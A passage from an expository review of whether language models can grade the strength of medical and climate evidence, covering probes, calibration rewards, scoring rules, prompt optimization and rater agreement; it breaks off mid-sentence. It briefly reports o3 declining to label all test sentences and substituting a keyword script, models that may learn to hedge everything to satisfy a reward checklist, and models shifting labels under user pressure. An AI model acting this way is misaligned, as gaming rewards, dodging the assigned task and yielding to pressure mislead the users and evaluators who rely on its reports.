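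Accuracy is also a poor way to judge the stated grades. A model that always answered "high" would score 2.5%, the share of test claims with that label, while one that always answered "moderate" would score 24.6%. A score just below 25% therefore depends more on which grades a model tends to give than on how well it grades evidence. The correlations are more informative, and they show almost no relationship between the stated grades and the labels.

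The result without examples excludes six models because they gave too few readable answers or gave the same grade more than 80% of the time. Tayebi Arasteh argues that excluding them, if anything, understates the gap. This may not be true, because a model that always answered "low" would have been excluded even though it would have beaten most of the probes.

### What the probes picked up

The paper's main measure is AUROC, averaged over the four grades. AUROC is the percent chance that a classifier scores a random claim with a given grade above a random claim without it, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The median probe reached 71.8. A classifier that only counted words and short strings of letters reached 78.9, and adding the models' activations lowered its score by an average of 5.6 points.

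The probes also did better on small models. In the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 75.7 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 70.4 for the 14-billion-parameter one. If the probes were detecting medical knowledge, they should have done better on the larger models, which should contain more of it. Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal largely reflects vocabulary.

Vocabulary may not fully explain why the probes' scores track the labels. After controlling for the word counter's score, the probes' scores still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the labels. The paper reports that this correlation was not significant in any of the 22 models, which is odd, since a correlation of that size across 3,093 claims would normally be well beyond chance.

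The probes succeed partly by detecting where a claim was published. All the "high" claims came from three small sources with distinctive styles, and "high" counts for a quarter of the average AUROC though it has only 77 test claims. If a probe identified those claims perfectly and scored 71.8 overall, it would average about 62 on the other three grades. Within a single source, the median probe scored 59.9.

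The signal did not carry over from one grading system to another. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of three systems and tested them on the third, where they scored 52.0, no better than chance. But this was a hard test, partly because the systems grade different things. One rates how well investigators ran a single trial, while another, the US Preventive Services Task Force's, grades recommendations, so a probe that had learned the first perfectly could still fail on the second. Also, when the largest source was held out, the probes had at most 346 claims to train on.

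Scores on new medical topics varied widely, from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest scores to topics whose claims all came from one source.

Steering can test whether a model uses a signal. Tayebi Arasteh steered six models by adding the "grade direction", the pattern of activations that goes with higher grades, while they were writing. The certainty the models expressed changed no more than it did with a random direction, as expected if the grade direction mostly encodes vocabulary.

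The paper suggests using the probes to flag claims with low or very low grades for a person to check. The median probe classified 70.6% of claims correctly, but flagging every claim would have been right for 72.9%. The probes rank claims better than chance, so they could help a reviewer decide what to check first, though a word counter would do that about as well.

### What the labels measure

Very few of the labels are judgments by a panel. Trialstreamer, a database that software compiles from reports of randomized trials, supplied 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims, or 96%. The software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this estimate and labelled the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low".

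The bands are relative, so a quarter of the trials would be labelled "very low" even if all of them were excellent. Tayebi Arasteh used bands instead of a fixed cut-off for the main analysis because most of the trials scored well. Each label also covers only one trial and only one of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating.

A model that sees only the claim has little information for grading the evidence behind it. One claim in the paper, labeled "very low", is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". It omits how the investigators assigned treatments and how much data they lost. An expert in appraising evidence could hardly grade it without finding the trial, and a model would have to remember the trial in detail.

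The other labels have different problems. Medical reversals make up 395 of the 513 "high" claims, and each is supposed to state the false belief that a trial overturned. The only one the paper prints in full states the trial's finding instead: lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning in a trial of more than 50,000 Sri Lankan households. It also describes this finding as a reversal. The text is true as written. A model that answered "high" would match the label, but the label refers to the evidence for a belief that the text rejects.

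The claims from the US Preventive Services Task Force often name only a topic. For example, "Screening for genital herpes infection" leaves out whether screening helps, so a model has to guess which statement it is grading.

The comparison also gave the probes a large advantage. They could learn from 14,425 examples that "moderate" was the top band for a trial and that "low" was the most common label. The models had at most eight examples, and their instructions were to rate the strength of evidence, not to predict a band. A model that applied GRADE properly could still have scored badly. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that other prompts or some training might narrow the gap.

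### Grade and truth in the activations

To check whether the probes were just detecting true claims, Tayebi Arasteh built a set in which grade and truth were unrelated, with 2,000 true and 2,000 false claims graded "low" and 117 of each graded "high". On this set, the grade and truth directions were orthogonal, and the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance (an AUROC of 50.4). Tayebi Arasteh takes this as evidence that the models represent grade and truth separately.

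But the probes identified the grade with an AUROC of 99.9, which is far too high for a task on which they otherwise score about 72. Almost all the "low" claims came from one data set with a fixed template, as in "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo". The "high" claims were either task-force findings in a different template or accounts of reversals, typically 130 words long. A probe could separate the two groups by style alone. Each group was half true and half false, so a probe that detected only style would also have predicted truth with an AUROC of about 50.

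A right angle between the grade direction and the truth direction is little evidence that they carry different information, because directions can be almost orthogonal and still share much of it. In the full collection of claims, where grade and truth are correlated, the two directions were 89.3 degrees apart, yet the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2.

The finding about stated grades is better supported than the one about a hidden signal. When models of up to 70 billion parameters grade a claim after seeing only the claim itself, their grades are almost unrelated to the quality of the trial behind it, so they are unsuitable as evidence ratings. The study does not show that the models know the grade and fail to report it. It also does not show how models would grade claims if they could read the studies, or how leading models would perform, since it tested no leading models.

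There are some signs that stronger models grade the evidence they are given more accurately. In Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 matched NICE on 69% of final grades. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models appraised papers on microbes and cancer. Their strength-of-evidence ratings were mostly within one level of the experts' consensus, but there were only 24 ratings per model, and on the five-point scale used, a rater who always chose 3 would be within one level of everything except a 1 or a 5.

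*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* found, however, that GPT-5's ordinary answers sounded more certain than the guidelines they were compared with. The answers closely followed the recommendations in four European guidelines on colorectal endoscopy, whatever the strength of the recommendation or the quality of the evidence. Explicitly instructing GPT-5 to match its wording to the evidence helped.

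### Confidence labels in climate reports

Despite their name, the IPCC's "confidence" labels reflect experts' judgments of the evidence. In *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports, removed the labels and asked models to restore them for a test set of 300. The four labels ranged from low to very high.

GPT-4 chose the right label for 44.3% of the sentences, and for 47.0% when given four examples. Three educated people without climate expertise averaged about 36%. All the models tested rated low- and medium-confidence statements too highly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were roughly twice as good at separating the confidence levels in the one report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as in the two later ones. The obvious explanation is that they remembered the earlier report, though the three reports also cover different subjects.

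Models had improved little two years later. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 48.7%, while a much smaller text classifier, trained on the other labelled sentences, reached 53.7%. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 sentences and eventually wrote a script that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The script scored 40.7%, which shows that in climate science too, the wording of a claim partly predicts its label.

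The paper's title refers to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with more, and 41.7% with the maximum. With 300 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way. The results give no reason to expect longer reasoning to help, and only weak evidence that it hurts.

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. However, the IPCC's reports are online, with the label printed in brackets after each sentence. The paper describes no step to keep these reports out of the search, so the model may have found the labels themselves instead of the evidence.

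*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 770 claims, each with an expert confidence label, from two US National Climate Assessments. To control what the models could read, the study gave them either the claim alone or the claim with increasing amounts of the assessment's own text about the evidence. From the claim alone, Mistral-7B was right 52.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 50.5%, both below the 53.9% that always answering "high" would have scored.

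The text about the evidence generally improved the models' labels, but the labels also depended heavily on what the user said. When the user said that leading climate scientists favoured a different label, Mistral-7B's accuracy on claims presented without evidence dropped to 4.3%. It rose to 38.1% with a description of the evidence, and to 58.6% when the model could also read the assessment's explanation of its confidence level. That explanation normally states the correct label, yet the model was still wrong about 4 times in 10.

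### Stated confidence since 2025

Models' reports of their own confidence can also be inaccurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and that several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated guesser.

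Small models often vary their stated confidence very little. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Better evidence doesn't necessarily change the confidence a model states. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a model made predictions from tables of patient data, sometimes with an explanation of which facts mattered most. When the prompt included worked examples, adding the explanation raised the model's accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3%, but its average confidence stayed at 93.7%. Without worked examples, its average confidence was lower, at 85.6%, again with or without the explanation.

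Some studies have varied the evidence while keeping the answer the same, which comes closer to separating the two quantities. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with text supporting the correct answer. Stronger versions of the text cited a respected source, gave more detail, reported newer findings or described a controlled experiment. Weaker versions cited, for example, an anonymous post or a witness. Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger versions, but their accuracy did not always rise as well, and it was lower with respected sources and extra detail.

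Another of their conditions shows why a single number is not enough to convey both confidence in an answer and the strength of the evidence for it. The supporting text reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. On 200 science questions, this text raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%, but the model's average confidence fell from 92.5% to 90.2%. Kim and colleagues count this kind of response as a failure to handle unreliable evidence. Confidence in the answer should have risen with accuracy, but a slight drop is reasonable if the number grades the evidence, because a guess is poor support for an answer.

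In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, read 45 invented cases and decide whether memory problems came from Alzheimer's disease or depression. The model also gave its confidence and a yes-or-no answer on whether it needed more information. Its confidence averaged 85% in the clearest cases and fell to between 75% and 78% when otherwise strong cases lacked a useful item such as a cognitive test, although the diagnoses were still all correct. The answer about needing more information is close to a judgment about evidence, but it is only yes or no and concerns one patient. The study also had only three cases for each combination of conditions.

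A model can be well calibrated without its confidence responding to the evidence, as Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) prove in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. Suppose a model diagnoses patients correctly 90% of the time with all the test results and 30% of the time with the history alone. If it sees both kinds of case equally often and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is 30 points too low with the test results and 30 points too high without them. When Li and colleagues gave models different parts of the same medical cases and trivia questions, changes in stated confidence correlated only weakly with changes in accuracy. The correlations were between 0.22 and 0.41 for the two strongest models they tested, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B.

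Even a model whose confidence followed those changes perfectly would not be grading evidence, because Li, Shung and Stadie define evidence as sufficient if the model can answer correctly with it. Under that definition, a model that already knows the answer needs no evidence.

### How much evidence an answer is worth

The closest study to the coins in Keynes's problem doesn't ask for a report at all. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told nine open-weight models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, about earlier tosses of a coin. They then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. Suppose that the old tosses had a proportion π of heads, and *m* new ones have a proportion κ. The estimate afterwards is roughly

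*c* + *a*π + *S*κ,

where *c* is a constant, *a* shows how much of the old belief remains and *S* how much the new tosses count. The old belief is then worth *m* × *a* / *S* tosses. For an ideal reasoner who has seen 64 tosses and gets 16 more, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the belief is worth 64 tosses, as it should be.

The models gave 64 coin tosses, written out one by one, the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses. They gave a summary with only the numbers of heads and tails the weight of between 9 and 151. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When the models first reasoned and wrote down the counts, they gave both the list and the summary the weight of between 58 and 67 tosses.

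Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that a model holds an answer without the evidence for it, and judges how firm the answer should be from the text it can reread. If this is also true in medicine, it would help explain why models graded bare claims so poorly, since those prompts contained no evidence to reread. But coin tosses are much simpler than clinical trials, and a model may remember some well-known trials in enough detail to grade them.

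### An experiment that would separate the two reports

None of these studies recorded both a model's confidence in an answer and its grade of the evidence for the same items, so they cannot show whether a stated grade is a separate judgment or only a restatement of the model's confidence.

A simple experiment could use an invented illness, so that the model has nothing to remember. The model reads how many patients recovered within a week in a well-run study and answers whether the next patient will. With a uniform prior, the coin formula from earlier gives exactly the same probability for a tiny study and a huge one:

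| Patients | Recovered | Probability that the next one recovers | 95% range for the recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 90% | 66 to 99.7% |
| 9,998 | 8,999 | 90% | 89.4 to 90.6% |
| 8 | 6 | 70% | 40 to 93% |
| 9,998 | 6,999 | 70% | 69.1 to 70.9% |

The right answer is "yes" in every row. Confidence should depend on the proportion who recovered, and the grade for the estimated recovery rate should depend on the number of patients. A model that only restates its confidence would give the first two rows the same grade and the last two lower grades. The prompt should state the uniform prior and how precise an estimate has to be, since raters can disagree about both.

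The researchers should ask for the two reports in separate conversations, so that one doesn't influence the other. For the first, they could use the question from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which shows a model its own earlier answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. The paper's ten verbal categories have boundaries at 70% and 90%, so a plain percentage would work better here.

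A third measure that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself is how much its estimate changes after new data. If eight more patients all fail to recover, the probability in the third row should fall from 70% to 39%, while in the fourth it should stay at about 70%. If a model grades the small study "low" but barely changes its estimate, the grade is right but doesn't affect how the model weighs the new data.

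Patient counts can only test whether a model's grade reflects imprecision. To test the other reasons for lowering a grade, researchers would need several versions of one trial report with the same result but different flaws. The versions should be equally long and use similar vocabulary. Before testing any model, researchers should check that a program using only word counts can't tell the grades apart. They wouldn't need an agreed grade for each report, only pairs in which one version is plainly worse.

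Confidence is harder to hold constant here, because a serious flaw is also a reason to doubt the answer. One solution is to tell the model that 90 of 100 earlier findings from trials with the same flaw held up, and to give the same figure for the sound version. The model's confidence should then be about 90% for both, but it should give the flawed trial a lower grade. A good track record is arguably evidence too and ought to raise the grade, so this part of the experiment would be less decisive than the part with the patient counts.

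## Training and prompting models to report strength of evidence

Developers can already train a model to state better-calibrated confidence, but this training can't reliably teach it to report the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a model considers two claims, each with a 0.9 chance of being true. The first is that an established drug prevents strokes. Several large trials support it, and the main doubt is whether the model remembers them correctly. The second is that a new drug lowers blood pressure. Its only trials are tiny and unblinded, but it is nearly identical to a dozen drugs that do lower blood pressure. A panel could count those drugs' trials as indirect evidence but would still rate the evidence for the second claim lower.

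If the chance of being right is 0.9 and the model reports *q*, its expected Brier penalty is

0.9(1 − *q*)² + 0.1*q*² = 0.09 + (*q* − 0.9)².

The expected penalty is lowest at *q* = 0.9 for both claims. A model that reported 0.6 for the second claim, to signal that the studies are poor, would double it from 0.09 to 0.18. Training on this score therefore discourages a model from using its confidence to convey the strength of the evidence.

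### Calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

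Under this scoring rule, a model always does best by giving its most likely answer. If that answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model honestly reports *p* as its confidence, its expected score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The most likely answer isn't the best choice under every scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher. Damani and colleagues' proof covers scoring rules with bounded penalties.

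Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, was trained on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, one or both of those paragraphs were removed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other data sets | Calibration error, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
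| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar data is still large, and Damani and colleagues found that the model could be highly confident in several contradictory answers.

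The missing paragraphs probably did teach the model something about evidence, since it had to be less confident without them to score well. But it could learn this only because it gave more wrong answers when paragraphs were missing. The stroke and blood pressure claims are equally likely to be right, so the reward does not distinguish between them. *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning, keeps the reward of correctness minus a Brier penalty.

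### Scoring the grade separately

To teach the difference, developers would have to score the grade as well as the answer. The model could report a probability for each of GRADE's four levels, and the ranked probability score could compare these with the reviewers' grade. Suppose that a model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, from high to very low, and the reviewers' grade is low. The score adds up the probabilities from the top:

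| | High | Moderate or better | Low or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Reviewers' grade | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.14. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 3, though some versions divide the total by three. Each column is a Brier penalty on a yes-or-no question, so a model's expected total is lowest when it reports the probabilities it actually assigns.

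The score suits GRADE because it accounts for the order of the levels. If the reviewers' grade is low, a model that is certain of "moderate" gets 1 and a model that is certain of "high" gets 2. Adding up the squared errors for the four grades separately would give both models 2, even though "moderate" is closer to "low".

This target rewards a model for distinguishing the two claims. Suppose reviewers grade the evidence for the stroke claim high and the evidence for the blood pressure claim low. A model that can't tell the claims apart does best by giving each grade a probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.5 per claim. If it learns to tell them apart, its loss can fall to zero.

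Developers could subtract this score from the calibration reward without giving the model an incentive to change its answers, provided that the correct grade doesn't depend on which answer it gives. If the model could choose what to grade, it might pick outcomes whose grades are easy to predict, so the prompt should specify the comparison, the outcome and the threshold.

A model can be trained on disputed grades without forcing them into a consensus. Suppose Anna rated the inhaler evidence low and Ben rated it moderate, and training scores the model against each of them. A model that gives each grade a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 both times. A model that is certain of "low" gets a penalty of 0 against Anna and 1 against Ben, for an average of 0.5. Training therefore rewards the model for reporting the split. But Anna and Ben disagreed because they used different thresholds.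 If the prompt states Anna's threshold, only ratings that use it should count, or the model will learn to treat a difference in values as doubt about the evidence.

Published reviews usually give only the agreed grade, so researchers would have to collect individual ratings. Agreed grades are easier to find. Wang and Chen, for example, took five-level quality labels from Cochrane abstracts and levels of evidence from American Heart Association guidelines. These labels are not interchangeable, because the association's scale depends more on the type of study than GRADE does. Its Level A requires several randomized trials or a meta-analysis, and its Level C includes expert opinion.

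### Rewarding the type of study

Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R³*, put a judgment of evidence level directly into a reward. They trained models in three stages: first to reason about medical questions, then to search for documents, and finally to combine the two. In the second stage, another model, DeepSeek-V3, assigned each retrieved document a level *e* from 1 to 6, and the document earned 7 − *e* points:

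| Type of evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Systematic review or meta-analysis | 6 |
| Randomized trial | 5 |
| Cohort study | 4 |
| Case-control study | 3 |
| Case series or case report | 2 |
| Expert opinion | 1 |

The quality reward was the average quality of all the documents the model retrieved. During training, this average was rescaled and added to the rewards for format, a correct answer and use of the documents.

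Like the grading prompt in MedEvidence, this hierarchy mostly replaces GRADE's judgments with a lookup. A meta-analysis of the five original inhaler trials would earn 6 points, although Anna rated that evidence low. A single trial with 10,000 patients would earn 5, regardless of how well the investigators ran it. The points do not depend on whether the trials agree, how precise their result is, whether they studied the right patients or whether companies hid disappointing trials. An observational study also cannot earn more points for finding a very large effect.

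The hierarchy also fits the documents poorly. About 43% of the collection the models searched was Wikipedia entries, which have no obvious place on a scale of study types. For a rare disease, a case report may be the best source available, but retrieving it lowers the average.

More fundamentally, the model is rewarded for finding certain kinds of documents, not for reporting how strong the evidence is. It could increase its reward by adding "meta-analysis" to every search. The quality term may still help the model answer questions. When Lu and colleagues removed it, their Qwen2.5-7B model's average score on medical benchmarks fell from 56.0 to 54.2. But those benchmarks don't require an evidence grade, so we can infer little from the drop about whether the model learned to judge evidence.

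### Rewarding appraisal

Researchers have already trained models on human ratings, including EvidenceGRADEr and RoBIn, which *Automating Risk of Bias Inference in Clinical Studies* introduced. RoBIn finds relevant text in a trial report and classifies the risk of bias, with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. But classifiers like these are separate tools, so building them doesn't improve a chatbot's answers. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* found only fair agreement between current chatbots and reviewers on Cochrane's original tool and poor agreement on RoB 2. It lists fine-tuning on medical texts among the steps needed before models can work alone.

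Several projects from 2026 train models with rewards for using evidence well. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rewarding appraisal. Clinicians helped write its yes-or-no criteria, and another model checked each reasoning step against them during training. The appraisal criteria are whether claims match the cited passages, whether the model points out conflicts between passages, and whether it says so when the passages don't address the question. Another criterion favours the most direct or authoritative source. None of these criteria covers how investigators assigned treatments, how many patients were lost to follow-up or how wide the confidence interval is.

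With these rewards, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 61.2% of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 56.5% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Its appraisal score rose from 26.1 before training to 48.5. The gain in accuracy is better evidence of improvement, because the appraisal score uses the same criteria as the reward.

The criterion for "uncertainty calibration" shows how such a reward can go wrong. A model meets it by hedging explicitly when the evidence is weak, for example with "limited data support this", but the written condition for failing is only that no hedge appears. Taken literally, this would also penalize a plain answer based on strong evidence, and a model could learn to hedge everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

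*MedAgent-R1* (2026), which rewards faithfulness to retrieved evidence, reports a similar result. Raising the weight of that reward from 0.5 to 1 increased the faithfulness score from 82.6 to 86.2, but accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%, which the paper attributes to hedging. The drop is small but in the expected direction.

*EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards consistency between a diagnosis and the clinical evidence in the prompt. This should reduce invented facts, but it doesn't train a model to give less weight to a poor study. A model could score well on consistency by reporting that an implausible treatment works, as long as the supplied trial supports that claim.

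None of these projects rewards a model for stating the right evidence grade, and nobody appears to have tried the ranked probability score for this purpose.

### Prompts, written and optimized

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, but a prompt can require judgments that the material doesn't support. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric brain imaging, has a model read sections of a single study and fill in a GRADE-style form. The model must rate inconsistency as low, moderate or high, although inconsistency can only be judged by comparing several studies. The form allows "unclear" only for publication bias. The model must also give the strength of a recommendation without information about costs or what patients want. Even when the form is complete, some of the entries can't mean much.

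A better approach is to use human ratings to improve the prompt. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, did this with GEPA, a program in which one model tries a prompt on labelled examples and another reviews the results and proposes changes. They used 30 examples for each of the seven domains in their version of Cochrane's original tool, then tested the prompts on 100 trials from ten meta-analyses. They compared GEPA's prompts with three that researchers had written for earlier studies, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the rater.

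| | Accuracy, GEPA | Accuracy, best handwritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 79% | About 30 to 40 points lower |
| Selective reporting | 78% | About 30 to 40 points lower |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 44% | Slightly lower |
| Allocation concealment | 60% | 61 to 70% |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 60% | 61 to 70% |
| Other bias | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete outcome data | 39% | 68% |

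The two large gains are less impressive than they look. Reviewers had rated 89 of the 100 trials low-risk for selective reporting, so always answering "low" would have scored 89%, compared with GEPA's 78%. The comparison also put the handwritten prompts at a disadvantage. Two of them had the model answer "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" or "definitely no", and Li and colleagues counted both "probably" answers as "unclear". Treating "probably yes" as "yes", as RoB 2 does, might have removed much of GEPA's lead. The third handwritten prompt was written for RoB 2, a different tool.

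GEPA did much worse on incomplete outcome data. Li and colleagues point out that reports often give dropouts in a flow diagram, which the models couldn't see. But that doesn't explain why the handwritten prompts did better, assuming they were tested on the same text. Part of the explanation may be that GEPA's examples contained equal numbers of low, high and unclear ratings, which could have led the models to flag too many problems in domains where most trials are low-risk.

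When the models disagreed with reviewers, they usually answered "unclear" because the report lacked some detail. In one trial that assigned treatments using "pre-labelled envelopes", the reviewers rated allocation concealment low-risk, but the model answered "unclear" because the report didn't specify whether the envelopes were sealed, opaque or numbered. Li and colleagues sided with the model. In the GUIDE study, GPT-4.1 was too lenient and accepted the word "sealed" as proof of concealment. Listing the necessary safeguards in the prompt can apparently correct that mistake, but it may also make a model too strict.

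Optimizing a prompt cost only about 25 to 50 cents per domain with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reflecting model, so review teams could easily repeat the process with their own ratings. The model would then follow their conventions, which would help keep ratings consistent, though the conventions themselves could still be wrong.

Prompting a model to reason step by step is less dependable. When Huang, Tang and colleagues tried it on LogiMed-RoB, the reasoning failure rate (how often a model gave the wrong rating despite having the right sentences) fell from 26.2% to 24.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 but rose slightly for Qwen3 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. Having code apply RoB 2's rules to the models' answers improved accuracy by 2 to 24%.

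### Learning the wording instead of the evidence

Training a model on grades is most likely to fail because the model learns which words go with which grade. The signal in Tayebi Arasteh's probes was largely lexical, which shows how easily this can happen. Li and colleagues also noticed that stronger models were more likely to rate a trial low-risk when its report was stylistically polished.

A good scoring rule doesn't prevent a model from learning to grade evidence by the tone of the text. Suppose a model has to distinguish moderate from low evidence, and the tone matches the grade in 90% of the training examples. A model that reads only the tone can report 0.9 for the matching grade and get an average ranked probability score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 it would get by splitting its probability equally. It will do just as well on new texts from the same sources, so the usual test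 on held-out examples won't reveal the problem. On texts where tone and grade are unrelated, its average score rises to 0.41, which is worse than an equal split.

Researchers can detect this with the paired trial reports described earlier, which differ in a flaw but not in vocabulary. A report on the inhaler could contain either of these sentences:

- The pharmacist knew which inhaler each patient had, but the doctors who decided on admissions did not.
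- The doctors who decided on admissions knew which inhaler each patient had, but the pharmacist did not.

The sentences contain the same words, but the second describes a serious flaw, so a model that grades evidence accurately should shift its probabilities towards the lower grades.

Another kind of pair would change the tone but not the evidence. One version could say that the inhaler "strikingly reduced" admissions and the other that admissions "were somewhat lower", with identical numbers and methods. A model should give both versions the same grade. It needs to pass both kinds of test, because a model that always gives the same grade would pass this one.

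The two versions in each pair must differ in tone but state the same facts, because a missing detail can be a real reason for doubt. Removing every cue can also go too far, as in Tayebi Arasteh's Preventive Services Task Force claims, which name only a topic. A more useful precedent in the same collection is a set of 6,962 true trial findings, each paired with a false version that reverses the direction of the effect but keeps the style. Those pairs test truth, so pairs for evidence grades would instead reverse a feature of the trial.

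Developers could also train on such pairs, but a model might just memorize the typical flaws. They should keep some kinds of flaw out of training, for example by training on blinding and missing data and testing on allocation concealment.

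## What low human agreement means for checking models

People who test models as raters often cite low human agreement in the models' favour. The argument has three premises:

1. Trained people often disagree when they rate the same evidence.
2. Models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.
3. A rater that agrees with people as well as another person does is as good as another person.

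A model may therefore replace one of the human raters. Huang, Lai and colleagues nearly made this argument when they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 83% agreement with a kappa of 0.16 among human raters.

People do often disagree when they judge evidence, but how much they disagree depends on their instructions. In Minozzi's studies, kappa for the overall RoB 2 judgment was 0.16 in one team and 0.42 in another that had written detailed instructions for its topic. A developer who compares a model with the lower figure sets an easy standard. Low agreement may also be a reason to write better instructions before replacing human reviewers with a model.

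To support the second premise, researchers have to measure agreement between models and people in the same way as agreement among people. They usually compare models with a consensus and people with each other, which favours the models because a consensus contains less random error. If single raters have a reliability of 0.56 and consensus ratings 0.72, two raters correlate at 0.56, but one rater should correlate with a consensus of other raters at √(0.56 × 0.72), or about 0.63. A model that correlates with the consensus at only 0.56 therefore agrees with it less than a single rater should.

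Woelfle and colleagues compared human raters and models with the same consensus. On AMSTAR, a checklist for the methods of systematic reviews, two human raters each matched the consensus on 89% of items, while five models from 2023 and 2024 matched it on 53 to 74%. The second premise was therefore false for those models, although the human raters had an advantage because they had helped to form the consensus, and newer models would probably do better.

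The third premise can fail even if the other two hold. Suppose a reviewer answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One model answers all 100 correctly, so it agrees with the reviewer 80% of the time. A second model repeats the reviewer's 20 mistakes and makes 20 more of its own, so it also agrees with the reviewer 80% of the time but gets only 60 questions right.

### Errors that raters share

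Systematic reviews use two raters so that each can catch the other's mistakes. If two people each answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 4% of the questions. Two runs of the same model may both be wrong on the same 20%, and comparing them would then reveal none of the errors.

The same problem arises across reviews. Suppose teams differ in how strictly they grade, with a standard deviation of half a GRADE level. Over 100 reviews by different teams, the average error from strictness has a standard deviation of only 0.05 of a level. If one model with a bias of half a level grades all 100, the average error stays at half a level. A constant bias does cancel out when a reader compares two reviews, though, and developers can correct it everywhere once they find it. But a mistake that depends on a report's wording, such as trusting the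 word "sealed", won't cancel out in that way.

Repeating a rating measures a model's consistency, not its accuracy. In Woelfle's study, GPT-3.5 gave the same rating twice on 94% of items from PRISMA, a checklist for how well a review reports its methods, but was right on only 63%. Claude 3 Opus was less consistent, at 80%, but more accurate, at 70%. Marques-Cruz and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model 60 times and found it both consistent and accurate, but they could establish its accuracy only by comparing it with people.

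*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with similar scores on a medical exam, the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to medical mistakes. It measured consistency across related prompts instead of identical ones. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* raters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

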